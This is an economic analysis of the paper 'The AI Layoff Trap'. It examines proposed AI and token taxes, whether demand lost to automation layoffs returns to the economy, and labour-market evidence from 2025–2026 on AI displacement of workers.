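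A robot tax resembles the tax in the paper if companies pay it for each machine, and physical robots are easier to count than software. Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater want to tax both robots and tokens, according to OnLabor. The best-known existing "robot tax", in South Korea, was a reduction in a tax credit for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen mention research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Like the paper's tax, a smaller credit makes automation more expensive, but usually only slightly. In the running example, losing a credit worth 2% of the cost of AI would add 0.006 to the cost of automating each task.

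Ending the tax advantages of machines would do more. The MIT Stone Center argues that American companies have automated work even where machines are hardly better than people, because labour is taxed at 25.5% and software and equipment at 5%. If those rates applied directly to what firms pay for AI, raising the 5% rate to 25.5% would add about 0.06 per task, and firms would automate 59% of their tasks. This change may be easier to pass because a government could support it without believing in the layoff trap.

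Leddy found that experts of different political views support a "neutral" tax code but mean different things by it. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants the tax code to treat automation and labour roughly equally. The Tax Foundation wants companies to be able to deduct the cost of all kinds of investment, including data centres, in the same way. Neither policy would correct the demand externality, because that would require the tax code to favour workers over AI.

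Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and use it to give Americans shares in those companies. Because the tax is paid only once, it would not directly affect whether another company automated a task. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposes a federal trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. The fund would "tap tech profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). If the tax falls on profits, it will raise money for workers without making automation less attractive.

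The table compares these proposals in the running example, assuming that the tax applies to everything firms spend on AI and that AI companies pass the full tax on to those firms.

| Tax | Added cost per automated task | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tax in the paper | 0.30 | 35% |
| Taxing AI at the same rate as labour | 0.06 | 59% |
| Weinberg's 10% surcharge on tokens | 0.03 | 62% |
| Casar's 3% tax on AI revenue | 0.009 | 64% |
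| Ending a credit worth 2% of the cost of AI | 0.006 | 64% |
| A token tax that exempts business use | 0 | 65% |
| A one-time tax on AI companies' shares | 0 | 65% |

### Critics on both sides

Critics who favour light regulation argue that taxing AI would make workers poorer. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, predicts that automation will lower prices, increase consumption and investment, and eventually create more jobs than it destroys. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that taxes on capital lower wages by reducing investment and productivity.

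The layoff model leaves out most of what worries these critics. Output is fixed in its basic version, so slowing automation never reduces it. In reality, a tax might keep an accountant in a job that AI could do while a growing company elsewhere was looking for accountants. If people move to useful new work quickly, the critics are right about the tax, and the formula also sets the rate at or near zero. If people would otherwise spend years without work, society loses much less by keeping them in their old jobs.

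The Cato Institute also objects that a tax on AI capital would raise little money, because companies would respond by investing less. That matters if the goal is revenue, but the tax in the paper is meant to reduce spending on automation. In the running example, the recommended rate would also raise 0.105 per task, close to the maximum of about 0.106 at a rate of 0.325.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that politicians started arguing about which tax to use before deciding what it is for. Leddy reports that they expect a special tax on AI to slow adoption but achieve far less than its supporters hope, and that they would rather reform capital taxation in general. Falk and Tsoukalas want slower adoption, but Gordon and Patel's complaint applies to most of the bills, whose sponsors talk about saving jobs while proposing rates that would hardly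 change what companies do.

Other critics think the tax is too weak. Ganz's alternative, public coordination of investment, could influence the kind of AI that companies develop as well as how much of it they buy. Falk and Tsoukalas recognise that competition may lead companies to invest too much in AI that replaces people and too little in AI that helps them. Their tax would partly address this, because it would exempt AI that helps workers without replacing them. A general token tax would not give companies this reason to prefer AI that helps workers.

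Santens would use the tax to push companies to share the gains from AI. Besides adopting a four-day week, they could avoid the tax by lowering prices or paying a dividend to people who lost their jobs. In the model, the dividend would replace lost spending directly, though a company would choose it only if it cost less than the tax. Lower prices would help customers but would not replace the lost wages, and a company that cut its prices might take even more sales from its rivals.

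A four-day week would protect workers' income, but if people got only four days' work done, each task they did would cost the company 25% more. The company would then save more by replacing them with AI, so the exemption would have to end if the company started laying people off. Santens also wants to start moving to universal public health insurance. That could discourage automation more directly, because American employers often pay for their workers' health insurance, an expense they avoid by using AI.

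## Whether the lost spending comes back

Every result in *The AI Layoff Trap* depends on layoffs reducing total consumer spending. In the running example, the seven firms lose 0.35 in sales for each task they automate, because the laid-off worker has less to spend and nobody else spends more. But the money a firm stops paying in wages goes to other people, who may be customers too.

### Where a lost wage goes

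The AI supplier gets 0.30 out of a wage of 1. The rest goes to whoever integrates the AI into the firm and to the firm's owner. The owner's share shrinks as automation spreads, because each additional task costs more to integrate.

| Task being automated | AI supplier | Integration | Owner, before lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| At 35% automation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
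| At 65% automation | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

In the basic model, none of this money returns to the seven firms. Workers spend half their income there, owners spend nothing there, and AI suppliers and installers do not appear as customers. The firms also have some customers whose spending does not depend on these wages, but that spending stays the same however much the firms automate.

Falk and Tsoukalas assume in their model that owners spend nothing. In the June version, they explain this as a simplification of a weaker claim, that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Rich people already have all the groceries and phone contracts they want, so their extra income tends to go to luxuries, such as yachts, that other firms make. A supermarket chain cannot quickly start making them to recover the lost sales.

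That is plausible for owners but a weaker argument for the other recipients. The people who fit AI into a company include programmers, trainers and electricians, who also buy groceries. Some of the integration cost, however, may be disruption that pays nobody. The other recipients matter because, as the table shows, when firms reach 65% automation, 0.95 of the last wage goes to AI suppliers and integration and only 0.05 to the owner.

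### If owners spend their profits

Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to owners who spend part of their profits at the seven firms. If that part is h, each firm behaves as though the number of firms were only

N(1 − h) + h

If there are seven firms and their owners spend half their profits at these firms, this number is 4. Each firm then automates 61% of its tasks instead of 65%. The cooperative optimum stays at 35%, so most of the gap remains. Even if owners spent 90% of their profits at these firms, automation would fall only to 48%.

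Another result in the same extension seems to contradict this. When integration costs nothing, the externality disappears if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector. In the running example, ℓ/s is 0.35/0.70, or one half, the same share that barely helped above.

Integration costs explain the difference. Without them, the owner gains 0.70 from every automated task and spends 0.35 of it, which exactly replaces the worker's lost spending. With them, this is true only of the first task. At 35% automation, the owner gains only 0.35 from automating another task and spends half of that, which leaves total spending 0.175 short. The shortfall then grows because each dollar of lost sales is also a dollar of lost profit, which cuts owners' spending by another 50 cents and lowers sales again. The total loss per task is 0.35 at 35% automation and about 0.61 at 61%.

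The frictionless result also does less for owners than it seems to. If integration is free and a task saves more than it removes in sales, a single owner of all the firms would automate everything anyway, so from the owners' point of view there is no waste to prevent. Automation does hurt owners in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with ten firms. Each task there saved 0.30 and removed 0.50 in sales, so owners would have to spend 167% of what they saved to replace the lost sales.

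### If AI suppliers and installers spend too

The extension still leaves out the money that firms pay for AI and its integration. Counting that money changes the answer a great deal. Suppose that everyone who receives part of the lost wage, whether owner, AI supplier or installer, spends the same share θ of that income at the seven firms. The demand loss per task becomes

(ℓ − θw)/(1 − θ)

where w is the wage. The next table applies this to the running example.

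| Share of their income that recipients spend at the seven firms | What firms choose | Cooperative optimum | Wedge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 10% | 66% | 42% | 24 |
| 20% | 67% | 51% | 16 |
| 35% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 74% | 100% | −26 |

The trap disappears when recipients spend 35% of the money at these firms. This threshold is lower than the 50% that workers spend because laid-off workers also recover 30% of their lost wages from new work. If that 30% came from taxes on the recipients instead, the threshold would be 50%. When recipients spend more than the threshold, firms automate too little.

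When only owners spend half their income at the firms, the wedge shrinks from 30 points to 26, but when the AI suppliers and installers do so too, it changes sign. Falk and Tsoukalas present the extension as evidence that their result is robust to owners' spending, but it is robust mainly because none of the money paid for AI and integration returns to the firms in the extension.

How much of the lost spending comes back depends on what AI companies do with their revenue. They spend much of it on data centres, and Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, gives reasons to doubt that this helps many workers. A typical large training centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The same money invested elsewhere in the American economy would on average equip more than 10,000 workers. The comparison leaves out the construction crews, whose jobs are temporary,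 and the people who make the chips.

On these figures, the money is spent again on chips and buildings, but creates few permanent jobs. That makes it harder for laid-off workers to recover their income, but it isn't a shortage of spending. Krugman argues that data centres have so far come at the expense of other investment. If so, businesses are competing for funds and materials, which is nearly the opposite of an economy where savings pile up because nobody wants to invest them.

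The argument that spending is lost is stronger for a country that buys its AI from abroad. When a British firm replaces a worker with an American company's AI, the part of the wage it now pays that company goes overseas, and little of it may return to British shops.

### The same goods at lower prices

Even if the spending is lost, prices in the basic model fall until customers buy everything the firms make, so customers spend less money without consuming fewer goods.

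The next table uses the values from the paper's charts, with outside demand of 10 and one unit of tasks per firm.

| | No automation | Cooperative optimum | What firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Money spent at the seven firms | 13.5 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Goods sold | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Price | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.70 |
| Workers' share of the goods | 26% | 21% | 16% |

Automation in this model therefore changes who consumes the firms' goods but doesn't destroy consumption, at least if consumption means the things people get to use. Headlines about AI destroying consumption are wrong about the model in that sense. A laid-off worker can buy 66% less from these firms than before. A worker who keeps the job can buy 13% more, because the wage is unchanged and prices are 12% lower. Customers with income from elsewhere can also buy 13% more.

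Prices here fall because customers are poorer, whereas in the usual account technology lowers prices by making goods cheaper to produce or more plentiful.

Customers in the model spend a fixed total regardless of price, but real customers might spend more when prices fall. If outside customers' spending rose in proportion to the fall in prices, the seven firms would lose about 0.9 in sales at 65% automation instead of 1.6. The extra money would have to come from those customers' savings or from their spending at other businesses.

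Consumption could fall if prices were slow to adjust. At the original price of 1.93, customers with 11.9 to spend would buy only 6.2 of the 7 units, leaving about 12% of the goods unsold. Firms with unsold stock would probably cut production and lay off more people, who would then spend less too. Popular accounts describe this downward spiral, but the layoff model leaves it out because its prices always fall far enough to sell all the goods.

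### One industry or the whole economy

Whether the money can reasonably be treated as lost depends on what the seven firms represent. A spending share of 0.5 is far too high for a single industry. For an industry that receives 5% of workers' income, ignoring spending by owners and AI suppliers barely matters, because little of it would go to that industry anyway. But the trap is then tiny, because the wedge falls from 30 points to 3 and the lost profit to a hundredth of what it was.

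The effect becomes large only when many industries automate at once and each industry's layoffs reduce spending at the others. With a spending share of 0.9 and many firms, which is closer to a whole economy, firms would automate 70% of their tasks, while the cooperative optimum would be only 7%. At that scale, however, spending by owners and AI companies, on yachts or data centres for example, is also revenue for other firms. If those who gain the money once paid as wages spent or invested half of it within the economy, the optimum would rise to 44%, and the gap between actual and optimal automation would shrink from 63 percentage points to 26.

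Falk and Tsoukalas offer a reading between these two, in which the firms most exposed to AI are mass-market producers that sell to workers and cannot quickly retool to serve the rich. On retooling, they cite Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, who studied how much value equipment from closed aerospace plants lost when it was put to other uses. This reading is probably the best defence of the model, because it covers enough of workers' spending to matter and explains why owners' money would go elsewhere.

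It also weakens the claim that over-automation harms owners as a group. If spending moves from supermarkets to yacht builders, the owners of yacht builders gain, and an investor with shares in both might lose very little. Some waste would still occur while supermarkets had spare capacity and yacht builders had waiting lists, but its size would depend on how long the adjustment took, which a model with one period and one sector cannot estimate.

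### The dispute over Citrini's crisis scenario

Economists argued about much the same question in February 2026, shortly before the first version of *The AI Layoff Trap* appeared, when they criticized an essay by Citrini Research, a financial research firm. The essay imagined an economic crisis in 2028 caused by the automation of white-collar work. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, had warned in April 2025 of a "sword of Damocles" over office workers, according to Fortune (2026).

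Falk and Tsoukalas do cite the essay as an example of public talk that treats the process as inevitable, and they ask why firms that could see the fall in demand coming would not stop. Santens, one of the paper's direct critics, disputes its conclusions about basic income but calls its core idea "genuinely good". The replies to Citrini address more directly whether the lost spending comes back.

The economist Brian Albrecht made the fullest case in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). Citrini had written of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht answered that this cannot exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone. If workers' share of income fell from 56% to 46%, as in Citrini's scenario, the other ten points would go to owners of capital, who would spend some and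 save the rest, and those savings would fund investment. In the scenario, consumer spending collapses while investment in data centres booms. Albrecht thought Citrini never explained how the whole economy could then run short of demand.

Gerard MacDonell, founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, similarly argued that income from production "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it", according to Finviz.

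This is a fair objection to the layoff model if its seven firms are taken to represent the whole economy. But the accounting doesn't settle the matter, because output equals income in a depression too. If people try to save more than businesses want to invest, output and income fall together until saving matches investment. The claim that MacDonell qualifies with "likely" therefore still needs an argument.

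Albrecht also said that falling prices would naturally check Citrini's spiral. In the layoff model, prices do fall, everything sells, and there is no spiral, but firms still make less profit than if they had all automated less. The investment firm Citadel was more optimistic about the effect of lower prices, Fortune (2026) reported on 26 February. It argued that cheaper production lowers prices, which lets consumers buy more, and raises profit margins, which leads firms to reinvest. In the running example, profit rises by only 0.016 per task at 65% automation, which would leave firms little to reinvest. But that figure already assumes that the money paid to AI suppliers never comes back, so it is hardly evidence against Citadel's argument.

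Steinberg, another economist whom Albrecht quotes, argued that investing in AI makes sense only if people have the income to buy what it produces. Falk and Tsoukalas have a good answer. They show that this is true for firms as a group, but a single firm bears so little of the loss that it can find AI worth buying even if it expects customers to be poorer. This part of the paper holds up whatever one thinks about the missing money, and the Citrini essay made no comparable argument.

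Albrecht's remaining arguments concern how quickly people find new work. He writes that even if AI were better than people at everything, people would still have a *comparative advantage* in the work where they are least far behind. In his example, AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at in-person care. AI gives up ten units of coding for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave the care to people.

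This shows that people would have work, but it gives little indication of what the work would pay, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. Comparative advantage is therefore compatible with the layoff trap. A programmer who earned $60 an hour and now earns $20 as a carer has recovered a third of the lost wage, which is close to the 30% in the running example.

He also points out that the total amount of work is not fixed. His example is cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose. In the basic layoff model, output never grows, so workers earn less whenever their share of income falls. Output does grow in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). In its extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, but GDP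 growth rises to 15% a year. At that rate, GDP would grow by a third in just over two years, and workers as a group would then earn more than before. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, so many people could be short of money even as total wages rose.

### What interest rates and central banks could do

In the June version, Falk and Tsoukalas accept much of what Albrecht says about income. They write that the money workers lose "does not leave the economy" but moves to owners, who save more of it. If markets worked smoothly, the extra saving would push interest rates down. Businesses would then borrow to invest, other households would borrow to spend, and total demand would hold steady.

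They give two reasons why this might fail. Interest rates may already be near zero and unable to fall much further, as in the United States from the end of 2008 to 2015 and again from 2020 to 2022. The workers' loss may also be permanent. Someone who expects a similar job within a year can borrow to cover the gap, but someone who has permanently lost their earning power could not repay the loan.

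The point about zero interest rates is the stronger of the two. If rates cannot fall, nothing in the market pushes businesses to invest the extra saving, and total spending can drop. A permanent loss of income explains why the laid-off workers stay poor, and it would keep sales down at the shops they used. But it would not necessarily reduce spending in the economy as a whole, because other people can still borrow at the lower rates.

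Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study the same problem from the central bank's side. In their framework, automation raises how much the economy could produce but reduces workers' share of income. Workers spend more of their income than owners do, so demand may fall short and cause a slump. A central bank that cuts interest rates enough can turn the slump into a boom, but in the short run AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment.

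How this affects the layoff trap depends on what firms expect. A single rate cut that added a fixed amount to spending would work like the basic income in the paper. Sales would rise, but firms would still automate 65% of their tasks. But central banks don't usually act once and stop. If firms expected the central bank to make up half of any fall in spending, the demand loss per task would halve, and the wedge would shrink from 30 points to 15. If they expected it to make up the whole fall, the wedge would be zero.

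In that last case, firms would automate 70% of their tasks, which would also be best for owners as a group. Profit would rise by 0.245 per task, compared with 0.061 at the cooperative optimum without the central bank's help. Workers' income would fall to 51% of its starting level, slightly lower than in the trap. It would fall less if the boom created enough jobs to raise the income replacement rate, as Fornaro and Wolf's boom might.

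Central banks try to manage spending across the whole economy, but they have little control over where it goes. Lower interest rates mostly encourage people to buy houses and cars and businesses to invest, so they might not bring customers back to the restaurants and shops where laid-off workers used to spend. Those businesses could therefore remain in the trap even if total spending held up. The whole economy could be trapped only if the central bank had no room left to cut rates or would not cut them for fear of inflation.

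### How the authors' claims have changed

The paper's wording has moved toward these objections. By June the abstract no longer called an automation tax the "only" remedy, although the introduction still did. By November the claim that the alternatives "cannot" eliminate the excess had become a claim that they "need not". The newer wording weakens the argument for the tax, because a government can no longer rule out the alternatives without looking at the industry in question.

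The November abstract also contains a new claim about the whole economy, that the mechanism "can survive in general equilibrium under adjustment frictions". A *general equilibrium* analysis is one in which all markets adjust together, so money lost in one place has to turn up in another. The frictions are presumably the ones named in June: rich consumers who already have enough mass-market goods, producers who cannot retool quickly, interest rates near zero, and workers who cannot borrow against a permanent loss. The claim is modest and seems right, but it makes the trap depend on facts that are not in the model.

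The June version was less consistent. Its introduction explains how falling interest rates could hold total demand steady in an economy without frictions, but its closing discussion describes a trap that "no market force can break". The two claims are compatible only if the economy has frictions, which the closing discussion does not mention.

The June version also limits the case for an automation tax. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that once AI is so cheap that automating every task is best for owners as a group, there is no over-automation left for the tax to correct. Demand then settles at a floor, which is about 82% of its starting level with the values used in the paper's charts. Workers have still lost their wages, so Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. They say these two policies cannot correct over-automation while the trap lasts.

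They add that firms would gain too, because the recipients would spend some of the money on what the firms sell, but this is true only of profits before tax. If households spent half of the payments at these firms, a 20% profit tax would raise profits before tax by about 11% but leave owners with about 11% less after tax. Owners would therefore have reason to oppose the policy even if they acted together and fully understood it.

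## What the data of 2025 and 2026 show

The layoff trap matters in practice only if AI displaces many workers, those workers recover little of their lost income, and firms that depended on their spending lose sales. Falk and Tsoukalas would look for it in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, rather than at dominant technology companies. The sign they propose is falling profits during mass layoffs. They argue that this combination would be hard to explain without the demand externality, because in standard models profits rise when a technology cuts costs. In March, they said that AI had not yet displaced enough workers for the trap to be detectable.

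The sign is less distinctive than they suggest. Profits fall and layoffs rise together in most recessions, because companies cut staff when sales are weak. Firms that compete hard on price may also have to pass their savings from AI on to customers. The trap could also exist without the sign, since profits in the running example end up slightly above their starting level. Nearly all the evidence so far is about displacement. To tell the trap from a recession, a researcher would have to show that automation came first, that the people it displaced then spent less, and that firms with many rivals automated more than similar firms with few.

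### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The March version of the paper reports that over 100,000 tech workers were laid off in 2025, with AI "a primary driver" in more than half of cases. In the November version, Falk and Tsoukalas use counts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs and tracks announced job cuts. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for roughly 55,000 of them, or about 5%.

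The March figure may come from mistakenly dividing the 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in all industries by the 100,000 layoffs in tech alone, which gives just over half. The newer figures are a better guide to the scale. The 55,000 jobs are 0.03% of the country's total of about 160 million, while firms in the running example automate 65% of their tasks.

Employers then cited AI more than any other reason for job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, attributing about a fifth of the cuts to it. There are good reasons to doubt their explanations. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose products are selling badly, can make layoffs look like progress by mentioning AI. Another may avoid mentioning it for fear of a backlash. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Other firms lose those workers' spending in either case, but the model explains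 only the decision to replace workers with AI. The tally also counts announced cuts, which companies may not carry out in full, and leaves out vacancies that companies don't fill.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is the paper's main example. In February 2026 it cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". American payroll data up to June show no sign of such widespread cuts.

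Block illustrates one of the model's assumptions well. Its former employees are a tiny fraction of its customers, so the company stood to lose almost no sales by laying them off. It is impossible to tell from one case whether Block cut more jobs than would suit companies as a group. Its 40% cut falls between the 35% and 65% of the running example, but those rates come from illustrative numbers unrelated to Block.

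Falk and Tsoukalas also cite an estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that roughly 80% of American workers have jobs with tasks that language models could affect. The estimate includes jobs in which only a tenth of the tasks could be affected, and the models may only speed up some of those tasks. It indicates how far displacement might spread, but not how much has occurred.

### Hiring of young workers

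Payroll records show changes in employment without relying on employers' explanations for them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It finds no evidence of widespread job displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

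The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work. This roughly fits the first step of the layoff model, and it is the best available evidence that AI is replacing some workers.

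Some of the 19% employment gap may come from these young people moving from exposed occupations to other ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them are out of work. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other ones, and that ten then move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 members, so employment in the exposed occupations is 18% below that of the others, although nobody has lost a job. The effect of such moves on spending would depend on how much the new jobs paid, which the gap doesn't measure.

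Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Exposed workers might have worked for companies that were struggling, so it also matters to control for conditions at each employer. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a relative decline of 16% after controlling for such company-wide shocks. With the newer data, the results of such tests depend more on the choice of statistical model, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

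Even if AI caused the entire gap, the effect on total spending so far would be small. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of all workers, that a third of them would normally have highly exposed jobs, and that they earn half the average wage. If 19% of those jobs had vanished and the young people had found no other income, about 0.5% of all jobs and 0.25% of all wages would be missing. American consumer spending usually grows by more than that in a quarter.

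The gap is growing, though. 冷眸 reports that it was about 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. At the recent pace, the gap would take another seven years to reach 50%, and part of it might still reflect people moving to other occupations. But AI is improving so quickly that the pace could change a great deal.

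Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a post published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026, compared occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist with their tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, the number of young people hired on permanent contracts in France has fallen more in the exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

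But fewer permanent contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively do not have significantly different total employment from other firms. Part of the fall in hiring could come from lower turnover, because a company whose staff stay longer needs fewer replacements. If hires and departures fall by the same number, total wages may hardly change, though older employees may be more secure and young applicants worse off. The French results are therefore evidence against a general loss of spending so far, even if AI is making it harder to start a career.

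In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for effects of AI on unemployment in the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They thought this might be the first summer in which AI was common enough at work to visibly affect new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

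The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want work but have stopped looking for it. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate for recent graduates was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly in 2026. The survey evidence is compatible with the payroll data if young people who cannot get jobs exposed to AI are taking other ones. Those jobs may pay less, which would reduce spending without raising unemployment.

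Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home. This is hard to interpret because Journal du Net argues that jobs suited to remote work are easier to automate, but employers might also move such jobs to cheaper countries.

The wider American labour market was improving at the time. The economist Guy Berger tracks unemployment claims, job postings and other frequently updated figures. On 24 September, Berger (2026) wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the year's recovery seemed to have regained momentum after a pause of a few months. Such a recovery would be unlikely if AI were displacing people much faster than other employers could hire them, though it could easily hide trouble in a few industries.

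### What workers say happened to them

Surveys of workers can detect job losses that employers do not announce. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which ran from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That is fewer than 40 people, so the margin of error is about one percentage point either way.

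SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests, got a very different number when it surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among the Americans, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to come back (SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026)). The next table applies each share to a workforce of 160 million.

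| Source | What it counts | Share of workers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Announced cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI | 0.03% | 55,000 |
| YouGov survey for Dixon | Workers who say they lost a job to AI since 2023 | 3% | 4.8 million |
| SHL survey | Workers who say AI replaced them and their employer asked them back | 19.1% | 31 million |

The periods differ, but that cannot explain much of the spread. The number of people replaced and then asked back cannot exceed the number replaced, so either the two surveys measured different things or at least one is badly wrong. Perhaps some of SHL's respondents meant that AI had taken over part of their work. A loss of 31 million jobs would also be very hard to miss in payroll data.

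The YouGov figure is more plausible, though it depends on people knowing why they lost their jobs. It may also be too low if the sample leaves out people who are still unemployed. If the 3% figure is accurate, the effect on total spending is modest. If the people who lost their jobs recovered 30% of their wages, as in the running example, workers' total income would be 2.1% lower.

The same survey also shows some offsetting gains. About 6% of respondents said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% reported a promotion they connected with AI. If each promotion raised pay by 10%, these promotions alone would add 0.9% to workers' income. Some of these people would have been promoted anyway, so the true gain is probably smaller. The layoff model does not include such gains, because nobody in it becomes more valuable by working with AI.

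At least some companies have rehired workers. Ford admitted in June 2026 that automated quality systems had not worked as well as it expected. Over the previous three years, it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to find possible faults before parts reached the factory floor, SmarterArticles reports. Ford's chief executive put the savings on warranty and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars.

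Ford's over-automation differs from the kind in the model. Ford misjudged what AI could do and bore the cost itself, so it had a strong reason to correct the mistake, whereas a firm in the layoff trap has not misjudged AI and has no reason to change course. News of companies reversing AI layoffs is therefore not evidence that the trap exists, but it does suggest that some displaced workers recover their income sooner than the running example assumes.

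### How much income people recover

The 30% income replacement rate is illustrative, and the research that Falk and Tsoukalas cite suggests a much higher rate. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling companies in the 1980s. In the long term, these workers lost an average of 25% of their earnings, so they recovered about 75%. At a 75% rate, firms in the running example would automate 68% of their tasks, compared with an optimum of 57.5%. The wedge would shrink from 30 percentage points to 11, and the lost profit would fall to about an eighth of its previous amount.

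If everyone who found new work earned 75% of their former pay, an average income recovery of 30% would mean that six in ten of the people laid off had no income.

The Pennsylvania study probably understates the losses in one way, because it left out people who went a whole calendar year without wages. Losses also depended on local conditions, and a wave of automation would put many people in competition for the same jobs. But the study covers people who had been with one employer for years and had more to lose than most. The young people companies are now hiring less often have little experience tied to one firm and may be able to switch to other work more easily. They also had no established income to lose, so the model's assumption that people cut their spending after a layoff fits them poorly.

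More recent research confirms that recovery can be slow. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar cites Danny Yagan's finding of lasting harm to the people and regions most exposed to the recession that began in 2007. Studies of industrial robots and import competition have found similar effects. Chandar, who also co-wrote the payroll study, warns of a "messy middle" in which people cannot adjust as fast as the technology changes.

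He also explains why employment figures might miss the problem. Most people need to work to live, so those who lose good jobs will usually take worse ones instead of remaining unemployed. Their wages or hours would fall while the number of people in work held up. The income replacement rate would then be low without mass unemployment. Current data are least able to rule out this version of the trap. The payroll study provides some evidence against it, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in exposed occupations was changing but base pay was not. However, the pay of people who still have exposed jobs is weak evidence of what those who had to go elsewhere now earn.

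Economists disagree about the longer run. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked a panel for forecasts, and five members expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. The five included Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work the layoff model builds on. They also included Chandar, but he was looking about 50 years ahead and expected people to work less because they could afford to. People who stop working because they have enough money still buy things, so at most four of the five forecasts of job loss support the theory of the layoff trap.

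### Sales, prices and profits

If the displacement measured so far is small, its effect on sales should be too small to find in national spending figures. Even the earlier estimate of 0.25% of wages, which was deliberately high, would be too small to separate from the effects of changes in interest rates, tariffs and house prices. The strength of consumer spending in 2026 would therefore neither confirm nor refute the theory.

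Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Most used general-purpose tools for work such as administration and sales. The effects so far were limited and consisted mainly of higher productivity. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices.

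In the running example, by contrast, prices fall by 12%, and French managers do not seem to expect anything like that. They may think automation will be too limited to affect their customers, which would fit their forecast of moderate job losses, or they may not have considered other firms' layoffs. The survey does not show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence against the theory.

Managers are not planning for lower prices, which complicates the optimistic view that AI will make up for lost wages by making goods cheaper. If firms employ fewer people and keep their prices the same, their owners will collect most of the savings at first, though competition might force prices down later.

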